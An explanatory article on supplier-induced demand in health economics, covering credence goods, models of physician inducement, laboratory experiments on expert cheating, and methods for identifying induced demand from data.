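# Supplier-induced demand: how expert advisers shape what their clients ask for

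## What is supplier-induced demand?

Supplier-induced demand is demand that an expert creates by influencing a client to ask for something the expert doesn't believe is in the client's best interests. The term comes from health economics, where the expert is usually a doctor, but it applies to any trade in which the person who decides what work is needed also earns money by doing it.

For example, a dentist finds a cavity on an x-ray and recommends a filling. The patient can't read the x-ray, and the dentist will earn a fee for the work. The advice may well be sound, but the patient has no good way of knowing, even afterwards, because a filled tooth feels much the same whether or not it needed the filling.

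For *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2017), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent one test patient, always with the same x-ray, to 180 randomly selected dentists in Switzerland. He had a lesion that had not gone deeper than the enamel, and according to both the Swiss guidelines and four dentists who advised the study, it should not be filled. Fifty of the 180 dentists (28%) recommended unnecessary treatment, at an average estimated cost of 535 Swiss francs. They disagreed about what to treat, proposing between one and six fillings and listing 13 different teeth across their estimates.

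Bad advice was common, at least for this patient. It is harder to tell whether it was induced demand, because a dentist who misread the x-ray could write the same estimate as a greedy one, and only the greedy dentist would be inducing demand. The estimates were spread over 13 teeth, which seems at least partly due to honest disagreement about what the x-ray showed.

### Why clients delegate the diagnosis

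In most markets the buyer decides what to buy and the seller provides it. Medicine works differently, and *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (Arrow, 1963) gives the basic reason: the doctor knows far more than the patient about what a treatment will do, and both know this. Economists call this gap in knowledge information asymmetry. For example, a dentist can read an x-ray that the patient can't.

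Arrow meant that patients know less than doctors about the consequences of buying a treatment. Every producer knows more than the buyer about how to make the product, but someone who couldn't build a television still knows what it is worth to have one.

Patients' lack of medical knowledge is also hard to remedy. People learn about most goods by buying them repeatedly, but severe illness is too infrequent for that. Patients cannot easily buy the knowledge either because, as Arrow observed, a buyer who knew enough to judge the value of a piece of information would already have it. Patients therefore leave much of the choice about treatment, referral and hospital care to their doctors. Sometimes the law requires this, as with prescription drugs, which patients cannot order for themselves.

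A patient could, in principle, pay one dentist to diagnose a problem and another to treat it, but this would cost more than having one dentist do both. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, treat the saving from joint diagnosis and service as one of the two basic ingredients of the problem, along with the knowledge gap. A mechanic who has taken a gearbox apart to find the fault might as well fix it. In medicine, the diagnosis may itself require an invasive procedure, which makes a second opinion prohibitively expensive. AI assistants built on large language models now raise the same issue, because they can often do the work they recommend, and their developers may earn more when they do.

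Economists normally treat supply and demand as independent, and The Incidental Economist's *Supplier-induced demand vs. supply-sensitive care* starts its explanation of inducement from this assumption. The assumption can fail when the seller also advises the buyer. A demand curve shows how much buyers want at each price. If more dentists open practices in a town, the price of a filling should fall and patients will buy somewhat more, which is a movement along the same curve. But if the dentists have empty chairs and start to recommend fillings in doubtful cases, patients will want more fillings than before at *every* price, so the sellers will have shifted the whole curve.

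### McGuire's definition

*Physician-Induced Demand* (Johnson, 2014), an encyclopedia article on the evidence, uses the definition from *Physician agency* (McGuire, 2000), in which a physician induces demand by influencing how much care a patient wants "against the physician's interpretation of the best interests of the patient". The definition depends on the physician's own opinion of what is best for the patient, even if a guideline or a panel of colleagues would recommend something else.

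Persuasion is therefore not wrong in itself. A dentist who convinces a frightened patient to have an abscess drained has raised the demand for dentistry and has also done the job properly. Johnson considers it one of a physician's responsibilities to move patients towards the care that is best for them.

Two doctors can treat the same complaint differently and both act in good faith, so varied treatment does not prove inducement. Patients differ in how much they stand to gain from a procedure and in the risks they face. Doctors differ in experience, style and work setting, which changes the actual benefits and drawbacks of the treatment they give.

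The definition does not require a financial motive, though most of the research is about money. Johnson notes that it can also fit a doctor who responds to the risk of a lawsuit, for example by ordering a test that protects the doctor but does nothing for the patient.

One complaint about this way of thinking is that it ignores whether the care works. Labelle, Stoddart and Rice (1994), in *A re-examination of the meaning and importance of supplier-induced demand*, observed that in twenty years researchers had hardly studied how inducement affects patients' health. Their framework includes both the clinical effectiveness of the service and how well the doctor acts as the patient's agent. A doctor who is a poor agent can still provide effective care, since he or she might push a treatment purely for the fee and the patient might do well on it.

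### The perfect agent

To say that a doctor has departed from the patient's interests, we need a standard for serving them. Economists call the client a principal and the expert an agent, and their standard is the perfect agent. Pauly (1980), in *Physicians as Agents*, describes this as a physician who orders exactly the care the patient would choose if the patient had the physician's knowledge.

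Pauly sets this out as a small optimisation problem. The patient wants to maximise U(X, H), the satisfaction from health H and from all other goods X. Medical services M, at prices P, produce health, and income Y has to cover everything:

Y = X + PM

A perfect agent has to choose the right mix of services and the right amount of care. The last dollar spent on each service should produce the same amount of health, because otherwise the patient could have had the same health for less money. Care should stop at the point where a little more health is worth just as much to the patient as the other goods they would give up to get it.

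Medical training helps a doctor choose the mix of care, but it doesn't show how much a particular patient cares about health compared with a holiday or a new roof. The patient knows this better, and Pauly thought economists had paid too little attention to that. Doctors and patients have different types of information, and it isn't obvious that the doctor has more overall. A doctor with no selfish motive can therefore recommend the wrong amount of care.

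Insurance makes the benchmark ambiguous. A patient whose insurer pays nine-tenths of every bill will want care up to the point where it is worth only a tenth of what it costs, and a doctor loyal to that patient alone would order it. But all the insured together pay for that care, and Pauly argues that they would prefer every doctor to be stricter. Spending can therefore be too high even without any inducement.

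McGuire lists three ways in which doctors can influence the quantity of care, and only one of them is inducement, which means using superior knowledge to change what the patient wants. A doctor can also offer a fixed amount of treatment on take-it-or-leave-it terms, which works even on a fully informed patient, because patients can't resell an operation or buy half of one from someone else. The third way is to vary the quality or effort that goes into the service, which no contract can fully specify. Johnson therefore warns that a gap between the care patients get and the care that would be best for them is not enough to show inducement.

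### Fraud, error and the client's own wishes

Fraud overlaps with inducement, and economists use the word "fraud" loosely. Chiu and Karni apply it to suppliers who prescribe services that customers don't need, which would include much inducement. In its narrower everyday sense, fraud involves a lie about the facts, such as a bill for a filling that the dentist never placed. A dentist can induce demand without lying, by dwelling on what might happen if the patient waits and saying little about how often nothing happens.

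*Physician behavior and demand inducement*, an Incidental Economist blog post on McGuire's chapter, repeats Pauly's claim that physicians would rather tell the truth, other things equal, but would be "willing to surrender some accuracy for some amount of money income". The post's own, milder view is that doctors can induce demand without lying.

An expert who makes an honest error believes the advice they give, but is mistaken. The patient may be just as badly off as under inducement, with the same needless filling and the same bill. But the remedy is likely to be different, since changing how dentists are paid won't make them better at reading x-rays.

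Demand can also start with the client, as when a patient walks in and asks for a scan. Arrow mentions the common observation that widespread insurance raises the demand for medical care, which happens through patients as well as doctors. He also describes a less clear case, in which doctors prescribe more expensive drugs or more frequent treatments because it pleases their patients. A doctor who does that may be giving poor advice, but is giving in to demand rather than inducing it.

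### Credence goods

Other trades besides medicine have this problem. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) uses the term credence goods for goods and services where an expert knows more than the consumer about what the consumer needs. The term is part of a scheme that classifies goods by when buyers can judge them. In the examples from *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011), buyers know what petrol is before they go to buy it, judge clothes by inspecting them, and judge wine by drinking it. Buyers can't judge a credence good even after using it. A taxi passenger in an unfamiliar city, for example, can arrive at the right hotel and still not know whether the driver took the shortest route.

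Experts can abuse this position in three main ways. Suppose a car has broken down and needs only an engine adjustment. A mechanic who replaces the whole engine overtreats the customer, because the car runs no better than it would have after the adjustment. A mechanic who makes the adjustment but bills for a new engine overcharges. If the engine does need replacing, a mechanic who only adjusts it undertreats the customer.

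At first, overcharging only transfers money from the customer to the seller, but Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that it does harm later, when customers who remember the bill put off repairs and check-ups. They also explain the old advice to have the mechanic leave the replaced part in the trunk. The part is evidence that the mechanic replaced it, which guards against overcharging. If the customer can tell whether the part was defective, it also guards against overtreatment.

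Customers can usually notice undertreatment because the problem remains. For example, the car still won't start. Undertreatment is harder for researchers to study. Gottschalk and colleagues tested only for overtreatment, because a similar experiment on undertreatment would have meant withholding necessary care from a patient.

The method of payment partly determines which abuse tempts an expert. Under fee-for-service, a dentist earns more with each filling, so the temptation is to do too many. Under capitation, a family doctor receives the same yearly sum for each patient however often the patient comes, so the temptation is to do too little. Johnson cites several studies in which physicians on capitation spent less time with patients and provided less care. These studies don't establish inducement, since doctors might do the same with fully informed patients.

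### Where the idea came from

Arrow's 1963 article is about how society copes with uncertainty in medicine, and it is fairly favourable to doctors. William Savedoff, writing from the World Health Organization forty years later, judged that it marked the creation of health economics as a discipline. Arrow noticed that people expect a physician's advice about further treatment to be "completely divorced from self-interest", but don't expect this of a salesman. He also noticed that doctors hardly advertised or competed openly on price. He explained these patterns by arguing that patients cannot inspect what they are buying or insure against treatment that fails, so they need some other guarantee. The doctor's social obligation to do the best for them serves as that guarantee and is part of what the doctor sells. Arrow thought this obligation had real effects, though he did not suppose it was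 absolute in practice.

In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni coined the term credence goods, with repair services as a typical example, and argued that suppliers in competitive markets would persistently tend to prescribe more than the customer needed. They expected the kind of cheating to depend on how busy sellers were. As Dulleck and Kerschbamer summarise it, Darby and Karni discussed needless work where capacity exceeded demand, and bills for work not done where demand exceeded capacity. The argument was informal, and Karni, writing with Chiu almost fifty years later, conceded that it lacked the structure needed to derive subtler results.

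The concept of induced demand in medicine is usually credited to Evans (1974), in *Supplier-Induced Demand*. Robert Evans, an economist at the University of British Columbia, started from the same knowledge gap as Arrow but concluded that it lets physicians exert "direct, non-price influence" on the demand for their own services. If they use that influence differently when their incomes change, a model of demand that leaves out their behaviour is incomplete. It may even get the direction of an effect wrong, because having more doctors could push prices up.

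Evans supported this with data from Canada and the United States, where 10% more doctors went with roughly 8% more services. He described the figures as consistent with substantial influence by physicians, but they don't prove it, since doctors may also settle where people want more care. If he was right, training more doctors might not bring down prices. He concluded that governments could not rely on conventional supply and demand models to control prices or unnecessary use.

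Economists argued for decades about whether doctors induce demand. By 2000 McGuire thought the evidence, taken together, made a convincing case that doctors can influence the quantity of care and sometimes do so for their own purposes. He remarked that nearly everyone outside economics had considered it obvious that doctors influence demand.

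## When does an expert gain by recommending more than the client needs?

An expert who can raise demand does not always gain by doing so. An unnecessary filling earns the dentist a fee, but it also takes time, may make the dentist feel guilty, and may drive the patient away if the patient finds out. Economists have two main models of this trade-off. In one, a doctor takes the fees as given and decides how much extra treatment to recommend. In the other, sellers post their own prices, and clients use those prices to guess what treatment to expect.

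### A doctor who likes money and dislikes inducing

The standard model of the doctor's choice comes from McGuire and Pauly (1991). Lee (2026), in *Physician behavior for “invisible” treatment*, restates it compactly. The doctor chooses how much to induce so as to maximise

U(Y, I)

where Y is the doctor's net income and I is the total amount of inducement. U rises with Y because the doctor likes money, and falls with I because the doctor dislikes misleading patients. If the doctor has N patients and offers two services, then

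Y = N(m1·x1(i1) + m2·x2(i2))

I = N(i1 + i2)

Here i1 is how hard the doctor pushes service 1 on each patient, x1(i1) is how much of it each patient then gets, and m1 is the margin (the fee minus the cost of providing the service). The symbols i2, x2 and m2 mean the same for service 2.

Pushing service 1 slightly harder sells x1′ more of it to each patient, which earns m1·x1′ dollars. The doctor goes on until this money only just makes up for the discomfort, at which point

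m1·x1′ = m2·x2′ = −U_I/U_Y

U_Y is how much the doctor values one more dollar. U_I is the change in the doctor's satisfaction from a little more inducement, and it is negative because inducing demand is uncomfortable. The ratio −U_I/U_Y expresses this discomfort in dollars, as the smallest payment for which the doctor would induce a little more. The return on extra inducement must be the same for both services, because otherwise the doctor could make more money, with no extra discomfort, by inducing more demand for one and less for the other.

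Some doctors will therefore give only honest advice, because even a little inducement would earn them too little to make up for the discomfort. This can happen when the margin is thin, patients are hard to persuade (x1′ is small), the doctor is scrupulous, or the doctor is already rich enough not to care much about another dollar.

### Why a fee cut can raise volume

Suppose an insurer cuts the fee for service 1. Pushing that service now earns less, so the substitution effect gives the doctor a reason to do less of it and more of service 2. The cut also lowers the doctor's income. If a dollar matters more to a poorer doctor, U_Y rises and the discomfort of inducing demand is worth fewer dollars than before, so the income effect makes the doctor willing to push both services harder.

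Both effects raise the volume of service 2, but they work against each other on service 1. In *The effect of reimbursement fee changes on service production for laboratory tests*, Gjelsvik (2009) describes two extremes. With no income effect, doctors maximise profit like an ordinary firm and provide less of the service whose fee has fallen. With a very strong income effect, doctors have a target income and provide more of every service until they recover the lost income. Gjelsvik expects real doctors to fall somewhere in between. By 2000, McGuire thought the evidence was good enough to reject the target-income theory, though he also saw evidence that doctors pursue something besides profit.

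The income effect depends on how much of the doctor's income comes from the service. A cut in the bypass fee will substantially reduce the income of a heart surgeon who mostly does bypass operations. If Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, pays less for a caesarean, an obstetrician with few Medicaid patients will lose little income. Johnson expects the substitution effect to dominate in such cases. McGuire and Pauly also designed their model for doctors with more than one payer, so "service 2" can be the same operation on a patient with a different insurer. A fee cut by a public insurer could then lead to more operations on privately insured patients, for whom the fee hasn't changed.

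A simple example shows how much depends on the doctor's attitude to money. Suppose there is only one service, patients need 100 units of it a year, and the doctor can induce i more, so that the quantity is q = 100 + i. Income is Y = m·q, and the doctor's utility is

Y^(1−γ)/(1−γ) − c·i

The constant c is the discomfort of inducing one more unit. γ (gamma) measures how quickly money loses its value as the doctor gets richer, and when γ = 1 the first term becomes the logarithm of Y. One more unit earns m dollars, each worth Y^(−γ) to the doctor, and costs c in discomfort. The doctor therefore stops where

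m·(m·q)^(−γ) = c

Solving for q gives a quantity proportional to m^((1−γ)/γ). Suppose a doctor initially provides 150 units at a margin of $100, earning $15,000, and the fee then falls by 20%. For simplicity, the service costs nothing to provide, so the fee equals the margin.

| Value of γ | Units after the cut | Change in volume | Income after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 120 | −20% | $9,600 |
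| 1 (log utility) | 150 | none | $12,000 |
| 2 | 168 | +12% | $13,400 |
| Very large (target income) | 188 | +25% | $15,000 |

Under log utility, the two effects cancel exactly. The doctor earns 20% less per unit, but because the doctor's income has also fallen by 20%, each dollar is worth 25% more to the doctor, and 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. With γ = 2, the insurer saves only about 11% instead of the 20% it hoped for, because higher volume offsets nearly half of the expected saving.

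Costs make the changes in volume larger. If supplies and staff had used up half of the original fee, the same 20% fee cut would have reduced the margin by 40%, and the doctor with γ = 2 would have raised volume by 29%.

Theory therefore doesn't determine whether volume rises or falls when fees change, and the fee changes in Johnson's review moved it in both directions. The example also leaves out things that would dampen any increase. It lets the doctor add units without limit, but real patients become harder to persuade as the doctor recommends more. In Gjelsvik's version of the model, the extra work also reduces the doctor's leisure, so a doctor who is already busy has less room to make up lost income.

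### Prices that make honesty free

Unlike doctors, who often can't set their fees, a garage can choose its prices, and customers can see them before they hand over the car. Dulleck and Kerschbamer modeled such a market to work out when prices alone will keep an expert honest. The numbers below come from a later experiment they ran with Matthias Sutter.

Each client has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and the client can't tell which. The big treatment costs the seller 6 and fixes either problem. The small treatment costs 2 and fixes only a small problem. A solved problem is worth 10 to the client and an unsolved one nothing, but the client pays either way. A client who stays away gets 1.6. The seller posts a price for each treatment, and the client decides whether to come in. The seller then diagnoses the problem perfectly, treats it and bills the client.

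Assume for now that the client can see which treatment he got, so the seller has to charge the price for that treatment. The seller's incentive to recommend the wrong one then depends only on the markups, meaning each price minus its cost. Suppose the big treatment costs the seller 6 and the small one costs 2. If the prices are 7 and 2, the seller earns 1 on the big treatment and nothing on the small one, so he gives everyone the big treatment, including the half of clients who don't need it. If the prices are 6 and 3, he profits only on the small treatment, so he gives everyone that, and half of the clients go home with the problem unsolved. If the prices are 7 and 3, he earns 1 either way and gains nothing by recommending the wrong treatment.

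A client who knows the seller's costs can work all this out from the price list. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, who had language models play the same game, calculate what each kind of pricing is worth to the client:

- With equal markups the client pays 5 on average for something worth 10, and comes out 5 ahead.
- If the prices lead to overtreatment, the client always pays 7 and comes out 3 ahead.
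- If they lead to undertreatment, the client pays 3 for an even chance of getting 10, and comes out 2 ahead on average.

The seller earns 1 per client in each case, so when sellers compete, the one with equal markups should attract all the clients.

A seller without competitors should also choose equal markups, though higher ones, because clients who expect to be cheated will pay less. Clients will accept prices of 10 for the big treatment and 6 for the small one, which leave them 2 on average, just above the 1.6 they would get by staying away. The seller then earns 4. If the prices made overtreatment more profitable, clients would pay at most 8 for the big treatment, and the seller would earn only 2. If the prices made undertreatment more profitable, clients would pay at most 3 for the small treatment, and the seller would earn only 1.

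In this model, an expert gains from overtreatment only when the markups are unequal and the client is already committed. Dulleck and Kerschbamer think some trades have roughly equal markups. Many garages, for instance, set a standard time for each job and charge the same hourly rate for all jobs, and insurance brokers and travel agents earn similar margins on whatever they sell.

The result needs strong assumptions. All clients must have the same chance of a big problem and value a repair equally, and they must go through with the treatment once they hear the recommendation. They must also know what each treatment costs the seller, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit is a very strong assumption. A seller with nothing to gain by lying must tell the truth, though even slight guilt about giving the wrong treatment would ensure this.

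### Liability and verifiability

The seller in this example had to charge for the treatment actually provided because the client could see, and if necessary prove, which treatment he got. Economists call this verifiability. It rules out overcharging, so equal markups only have to prevent overtreatment and undertreatment.

The other safeguard is liability, which requires the seller to provide a treatment good enough to solve the problem, roughly as a warranty does. Liability rules out undertreatment, but a seller whose work the client can't check may still do the small job and bill for the big one. That is more profitable than overtreatment, since the bill is the same and the seller saves 4 in costs. Clients therefore expect to pay the higher price whatever is wrong with them.

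This does less harm than it seems to, because the higher price becomes a flat fee and each client gets the right treatment for it. The average treatment costs the seller 4, so competing sellers should mostly charge 5, which leaves the client 5 ahead, just as equal markups do. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) gives the example of a car with a leaking cooler. A mechanic who gets the same money for a new gasket as for a new cooler has no reason to replace the cooler when a gasket would do.

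Without either safeguard, the seller does the small job for everyone and bills for the big one. Clients who expect this will pay at most 3, leaving the seller a profit of 1. In the experiment, a seller who didn't trade got 1.6, so a seller with a single client should refuse to trade at that price, and the market should collapse. Competition can restore trade, because a seller who attracts two clients earns 2, but clients with a big problem still don't get it solved.

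### The laboratory test

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter had 936 students play 16 versions of this game, with and without liability, verifiability, competition and reputation. They played for real money in groups of four sellers and four clients, for 16 rounds. The table gives the results when each client met one randomly chosen seller and couldn't recognise sellers from earlier rounds. "Gains realised" is the share of the possible profit from trading that the players made.

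| Safeguard | Gains realised, in theory | Gains realised, in the experiment | Clients who traded | Undertreatment | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 18% | 45% | 53% | 88% |
| Liability | 100% | 84% | 82% | impossible | 75% |
| Verifiability | 100% | 16% | 50% | 60% | impossible |
| Both | 100% | 81% | 82% | impossible | impossible |

In the experiment, liability worked almost as well as theory predicts, but verifiability had no effect, although in theory it should work equally well. This result undermines the old advice to ask the mechanic for the replaced part, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer supported in 2006 and abandoned after the experiment.

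One reason for the failure is that sellers hardly ever posted equal markups. Under verifiability alone, they did so in about 4% of cases, while about 95% of their price lists made undertreatment more profitable. They most often charged 8 for the big treatment and 6 for the small one. The markups were 2 and 4, so a seller gained 2 by undertreating. These prices still look fair, because an honest seller and the client would each earn 3 on average.

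Even sellers who used equal markups overtreated 40% of the clients with small problems. At prices of 8 and 4, a seller who treats a small problem honestly earns 2 and the client earns 6. If the seller overtreats, both earn 2. Some sellers apparently disliked seeing the client do better, and equal markups let them prevent it at no cost to themselves. Under liability alone, overtreating out of spite would cost the seller 4 and wouldn't change the client's bill, which may be why liability worked so well.

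Some sellers also treated clients better than the theory predicts. With no safeguards, 27% of them gave the right treatment in every round. Clients were rather trusting. Without liability, they earned about 1 per round on average, when they could have earned 1.6 by not trading. But they did learn from bad experiences. After a treatment that worked, 57% traded in the next round, compared with 32% after undertreatment.

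Students playing for about 14 euros may not behave like professional experts. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a similar experiment in which car mechanics provided unnecessary services significantly more often than other participants did. In the versions of the 2011 experiment shown above, only 2% to 6% of clients with small problems were overtreated, whereas overtreatment seems to be the bigger problem in medicine.

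Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter give several reasons for this difference. Doctors' fees are often set by someone else and may reward the costlier treatment. Insured patients have less reason to worry about overtreatment. Real diagnosis is also uncertain, so a doctor who could be sued for doing too little has a reason to overtreat. Liability, the safeguard that worked best in the laboratory, could therefore encourage overtreatment in a hospital. It is also hard to enforce there, since a patient can't easily prove to a court that he is still in pain.

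### What holds experts back

In the McGuire–Pauly model, conscience is the main limit on inducement. Pauly (1980), in *Physician Information and the Consumer's Demand for Care*, shows that conscience also helps to explain why inducement might increase when doctors become poorer. In his simplest model, doctors set their own prices and care only about income, so they already distort their advice as much as is profitable. If more doctors arrive and each has fewer patients, the most profitable advice stays the same. For the model to predict that poorer doctors give worse advice, Pauly had to assume that doctors value accuracy for its own sake and so had been distorting their advice less than was profitable.

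An expert's conscience may also weaken when the client isn't paying. Lee makes this argument about traffic accidents in South Korea, where the insurer of the driver at fault pays the victim's medical bills. Practitioners of Korean herbal medicine received 23% of these payments in 2015 and 43% in 2019. Lee suggests that they feel less discomfort about inducing demand than conventional doctors do, partly because insurers find herbal treatment hard to review. In a sample of 187 outpatients from 2017, differences in age, income and similar characteristics did not explain why the heaviest users of herbal care made so many more visits. But Lee didn't measure how badly the patients were hurt or any practitioner's discomfort, so this is weak evidence about conscience.

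Clients can also refuse a recommendation. Pauly argues that patients who are nearly certain what they need will ignore bad advice, while those who trust the doctor completely will follow any advice. Among patients between these extremes, he could not show that the better informed always respond less to the doctor's advice. Patients can judge a doctor by their own results or their friends', but one result is rarely enough to judge by, because people get better or worse for many reasons.

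Reputation should restrain sellers because a client who feels cheated can go elsewhere. In the laboratory, it did so only partly. When clients could recognise sellers, but had no safeguards and no choice of seller, trade rose from 45% to 63% and overcharging fell from 88% to 62%. Undertreatment stayed about the same, at 56%, so clients trusted sellers more without getting better treatment. Earlier experiments by Steffen Huck and colleagues found much larger benefits from reputation, but their buyers always discovered bad quality. A client who gets the small treatment for a small problem does not learn how the seller would have treated a big one.

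Competition cut prices by about two points in the experiment and brought in more clients. With liability in place, clients' average profit more than doubled, from 2.1 to 4.6. With no safeguards, trade rose to 73%, but players realised only 13% of the possible gains because sellers kept undertreating. When clients could verify the treatment, competition raised the gains realised from 16% to 34%, and to 46% when clients could also recognise the sellers.

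Competition may even make advice worse when sellers can't compete on price. In Pauly's model, doctors with fixed fees who lose income to new rivals may give less accurate advice to recover some of it.

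## How can induced demand be told apart from demand clients would have had anyway?

If doctors who lose patients to new rivals push more care on the patients they have left, places with more doctors per head should also have more care per head. Many do, but this alone proves very little, because doctors may have gone where people already needed more care. *Identification of Supplier Induced Demand in the Health Care Sector* (Auster and Oaxaca, 1981) quotes a story in which the Russian government sent doctors to the areas worst affected by a cholera epidemic. The peasants of one province murdered their doctors after noticing that cholera was most common where there were the most doctors.

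An economist who finds more operations where there are more doctors can get the causation backwards. Doctors choose where to practise, and they have good reason to settle where people are ill, rich or well insured. Even when the doctors come first, care can increase without their inducing demand. Patients who live near a doctor spend less time travelling and waiting, so they make more visits. Or the existing doctors may have been so busy that they turned people away, and the newcomers treat people who already wanted care.

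Economists call this an identification problem, because the same data fit several different causes. Johnson says a researcher would ideally compare how much care each doctor believes is best for the patient with how much the patient gets. Nobody can directly observe what a doctor believes, so researchers have to look for indirect evidence.

### Surgeons and hotel receipts

Fuchs (1978) made one of the best-known attempts to separate the two in *The Supply of Surgeons and the Demand for Operations*. He chose surgery partly because some rival explanations are less plausible there. American surgeons performed an average of 150 to 200 operations a year but considered 400 to 500 a full workload, so few patients can have been waiting for a free surgeon. Travel time should also matter less to patients who are about to spend time in hospital anyway.

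That still left the possibility that surgeons move to where people want operations. Fuchs dealt with this in two steps, a method called two-stage least squares. He first predicted the number of surgeons per 100,000 people in each area from things that make a place attractive to live in:

Ŝ = a0 + a1·(hotel receipts per person) + a2·(city or not) + a3·(percent white)

He then used the prediction Ŝ, instead of the actual number of surgeons, to explain the number of operations Q:

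Q = b0 + b1·Ŝ + b2·(income)

He also tried versions with other variables. Surgeons like to live in places that people like to visit, where hotels do well, but full hotels don't create a need for surgery. If Q still rises with Ŝ, the surgeons appear to be causing the operations. Economists call variables like hotel receipts instruments.

Fuchs compared 22 areas, the urban and rural parts of 11 American regions, using household surveys from 1963 and 1970 that each covered more than 100,000 people. Each additional surgeon was associated with 40 to 60 more operations a year. In 1970 the average area had about 30 surgeons and 5,600 operations per 100,000 people, so 10% more surgeons corresponded to about 150 more operations per 100,000 people, or roughly 3%. When Fuchs used the actual number of surgeons instead of the predicted number, the effect was 8% to 40% larger, which suggests that surgeons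 follow demand to some extent.

Two other results pointed towards inducement. Where surgeons were more plentiful, the mix of operations shifted towards procedures that doctors rated as less urgent. Fees also seemed to be higher there, although more competition should have lowered them. Fuchs's two-stage estimate of the effect on fees was not statistically significant, however.

Areas with many surgeons may also have better ones, and patients may be more willing to have an operation when the surgeon is good. Fuchs replied with a rough calculation, which assumed that 10% more surgeons meant 3% better quality and that 3% better quality would raise demand by 0.9%. That increase is less than a third of the effect he found, though both assumptions were guesses.

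The instruments are harder to defend. They work only if they affect operations solely through the number of surgeons, but city life or a region's wealth could easily affect demand directly. Johnson reports that Jonathan Gruber and Maria Owings raised a similar concern about the share of the bill that patients pay themselves. Fuchs had no good measure of this share, which probably varies with both demand and the attractiveness of an area. He tried adding the percentage of people with surgical insurance, and it made no appreciable difference, but he thought the figures were inaccurate.

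Wilensky and Rossiter (1983), in *The Relative Importance of Physician-induced Demand in the Demand for Medical Care*, object more generally that tastes, income, illness and insurance all affect how much care people use and also vary with the number of doctors. To isolate the effect of doctors, a researcher needs a factor that attracts doctors without changing how much care patients want. Such a factor is hard to find when comparing whole regions at a single point in time. Auster and Oaxaca concluded that the usual test may not be feasible with this kind of data.

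### Obstetricians who "induce" births

Fuchs left childbirth out of his count of operations because the number of deliveries depends mainly on how many women conceive. Dranove and Wehner (1994), in *Physician-Induced Demand for Childbirths*, saw that childbirth was therefore a good test of the method. An obstetrician can persuade a patient to have a caesarean but has little influence over whether she has a baby, so a sound method should show that the number of obstetricians has almost no effect on the number of births.

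Using two-stage least squares, Dranove and Wehner found, spuriously, that obstetricians increase the number of births. They traced this result to at least two faults. The first stage was not identified, meaning that it did not properly isolate differences in the supply of doctors that were unrelated to demand. The method also did not adequately account for patients who travel to another area for care. If a woman from the countryside gives birth in a city hospital, she adds to the city's births but not to its population, so the city appears to have both more obstetricians and a higher birth rate.

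Gaynor (1994), in *Issues in the Industrial Organization of the Market for Physician Services*, called this probably the most damning criticism of the research on doctor numbers. If the method can find inducement where there is almost none, a positive result from it is weak evidence. This doesn't show that Fuchs's 3% is wrong. His survey counted operations by where the patient lived, which avoids the crudest form of the border problem. The rate of operations in cities was 1.75 times the rural rate in hospital records, but only 1.10 times in the survey.

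Later researchers have looked for better settings. Dzampe and Takahashi (2021), in *Competition and physician-induced demand in a healthcare market with regulated price*, studied insurance claims for high blood pressure in Ghana from 2017 to 2019. The national insurer sets prices, so new doctors can't attract patients by charging less. Its contracts forbid doctors to turn insured patients away, and poor transport discourages people from travelling to another district. Patients made more visits where there were more doctors per head, and doctors' revenue from medication also rose.

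Dzampe and Takahashi use a district's population and its share of men as instruments, since doctors prefer large districts and the prosperous mining and cocoa areas where many men work. This rules out several rival explanations, but perhaps not the possibility that patients seek more care because their journeys are shorter. People in more populous districts may also live closer to a clinic, and if so, the population instrument would not remove the effect of travel.

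Other studies find much smaller effects. McRae and Butler (2014), in *Supply and demand in physician markets*, followed 816 areas of Australia for eight years, which let them compare each area with itself over time. The number of family doctors had a statistically significant direct effect on demand, but they describe it as "almost immaterial". They did not try to separate inducement from easier access.

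Wilensky and Rossiter instead asked who had arranged each visit. In an American survey of 14,000 households in 1977 and 1978, doctors had arranged 39% of visits and patients 52%, with the rest referrals or unknown. A visit the doctor arranges is not necessarily induced, since a patient with stitches needs to come back. But if shorter journeys explained the extra visits in places with more doctors, patients there should also arrange more visits themselves. Gaynor reports that the survey gave some evidence of a very small inducement effect on visits that patients had not arranged, and none on visits that they had. In *Identification of Physician-Induced Demand* (1984), Rossiter and Wilensky found further support in spending data, after allowing for each patient's insurance.

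### Patients who know as much as the doctor

Another way to look for inducement is to compare patients who differ in how easily a doctor could mislead them. *What Is Unnecessary Surgery* proposes that an operation is necessary if a "fully informed consumer" would choose it. A doctor who falls ill is the closest match to such a consumer. If surgeons take advantage of patients' ignorance, they should operate less on other doctors than on everyone else.

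The first study to check this found the opposite. In 1974 John Bunker and Byron Brown compared how often doctors' families and the families of lawyers, ministers and businessmen had seven operations that leave a lot to the surgeon's judgment. Johnson reports that the doctors' families had at least as many operations as the other professional families in the same county. Wilensky and Rossiter put the rate for doctors and their spouses at 25% to 30% above that of the general population. A 1982 study by Joel Hay and Michael Leahy allowed for income, insurance and self-reported health, and still found that doctors and their families used more care.

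This would be evidence against induced demand if doctors differed from other people only in knowledge, but they differ in other ways too. They may pay less for treatment, have easier access to it, or believe in it more. Bunker and Brown concluded that doctors must want more care for reasons the study had not measured. If so, doctors might have wanted even more operations than they got, and inducement could have hidden part of the difference by raising the number of operations other patients had.

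Nearly twenty years later, Domenighetti and colleagues (1993) found the opposite in a Swiss survey, *Revisiting the Most Informed Consumer of Surgical Services*. They used a questionnaire to ask about seven common operations and adjusted for age and sex. Johnson reports that, overall, the average person was one-third more likely to have had surgery than a doctor or a doctor's relative. The general population had significantly more of every operation except appendectomy. That exception fits inducement rather well, because a surgeon's persuasion usually makes little difference to whether an inflamed appendix is removed. But the Swiss survey has the same weakness as the American ones, since Swiss doctors may also differ from their patients in health or in their preference for surgery.

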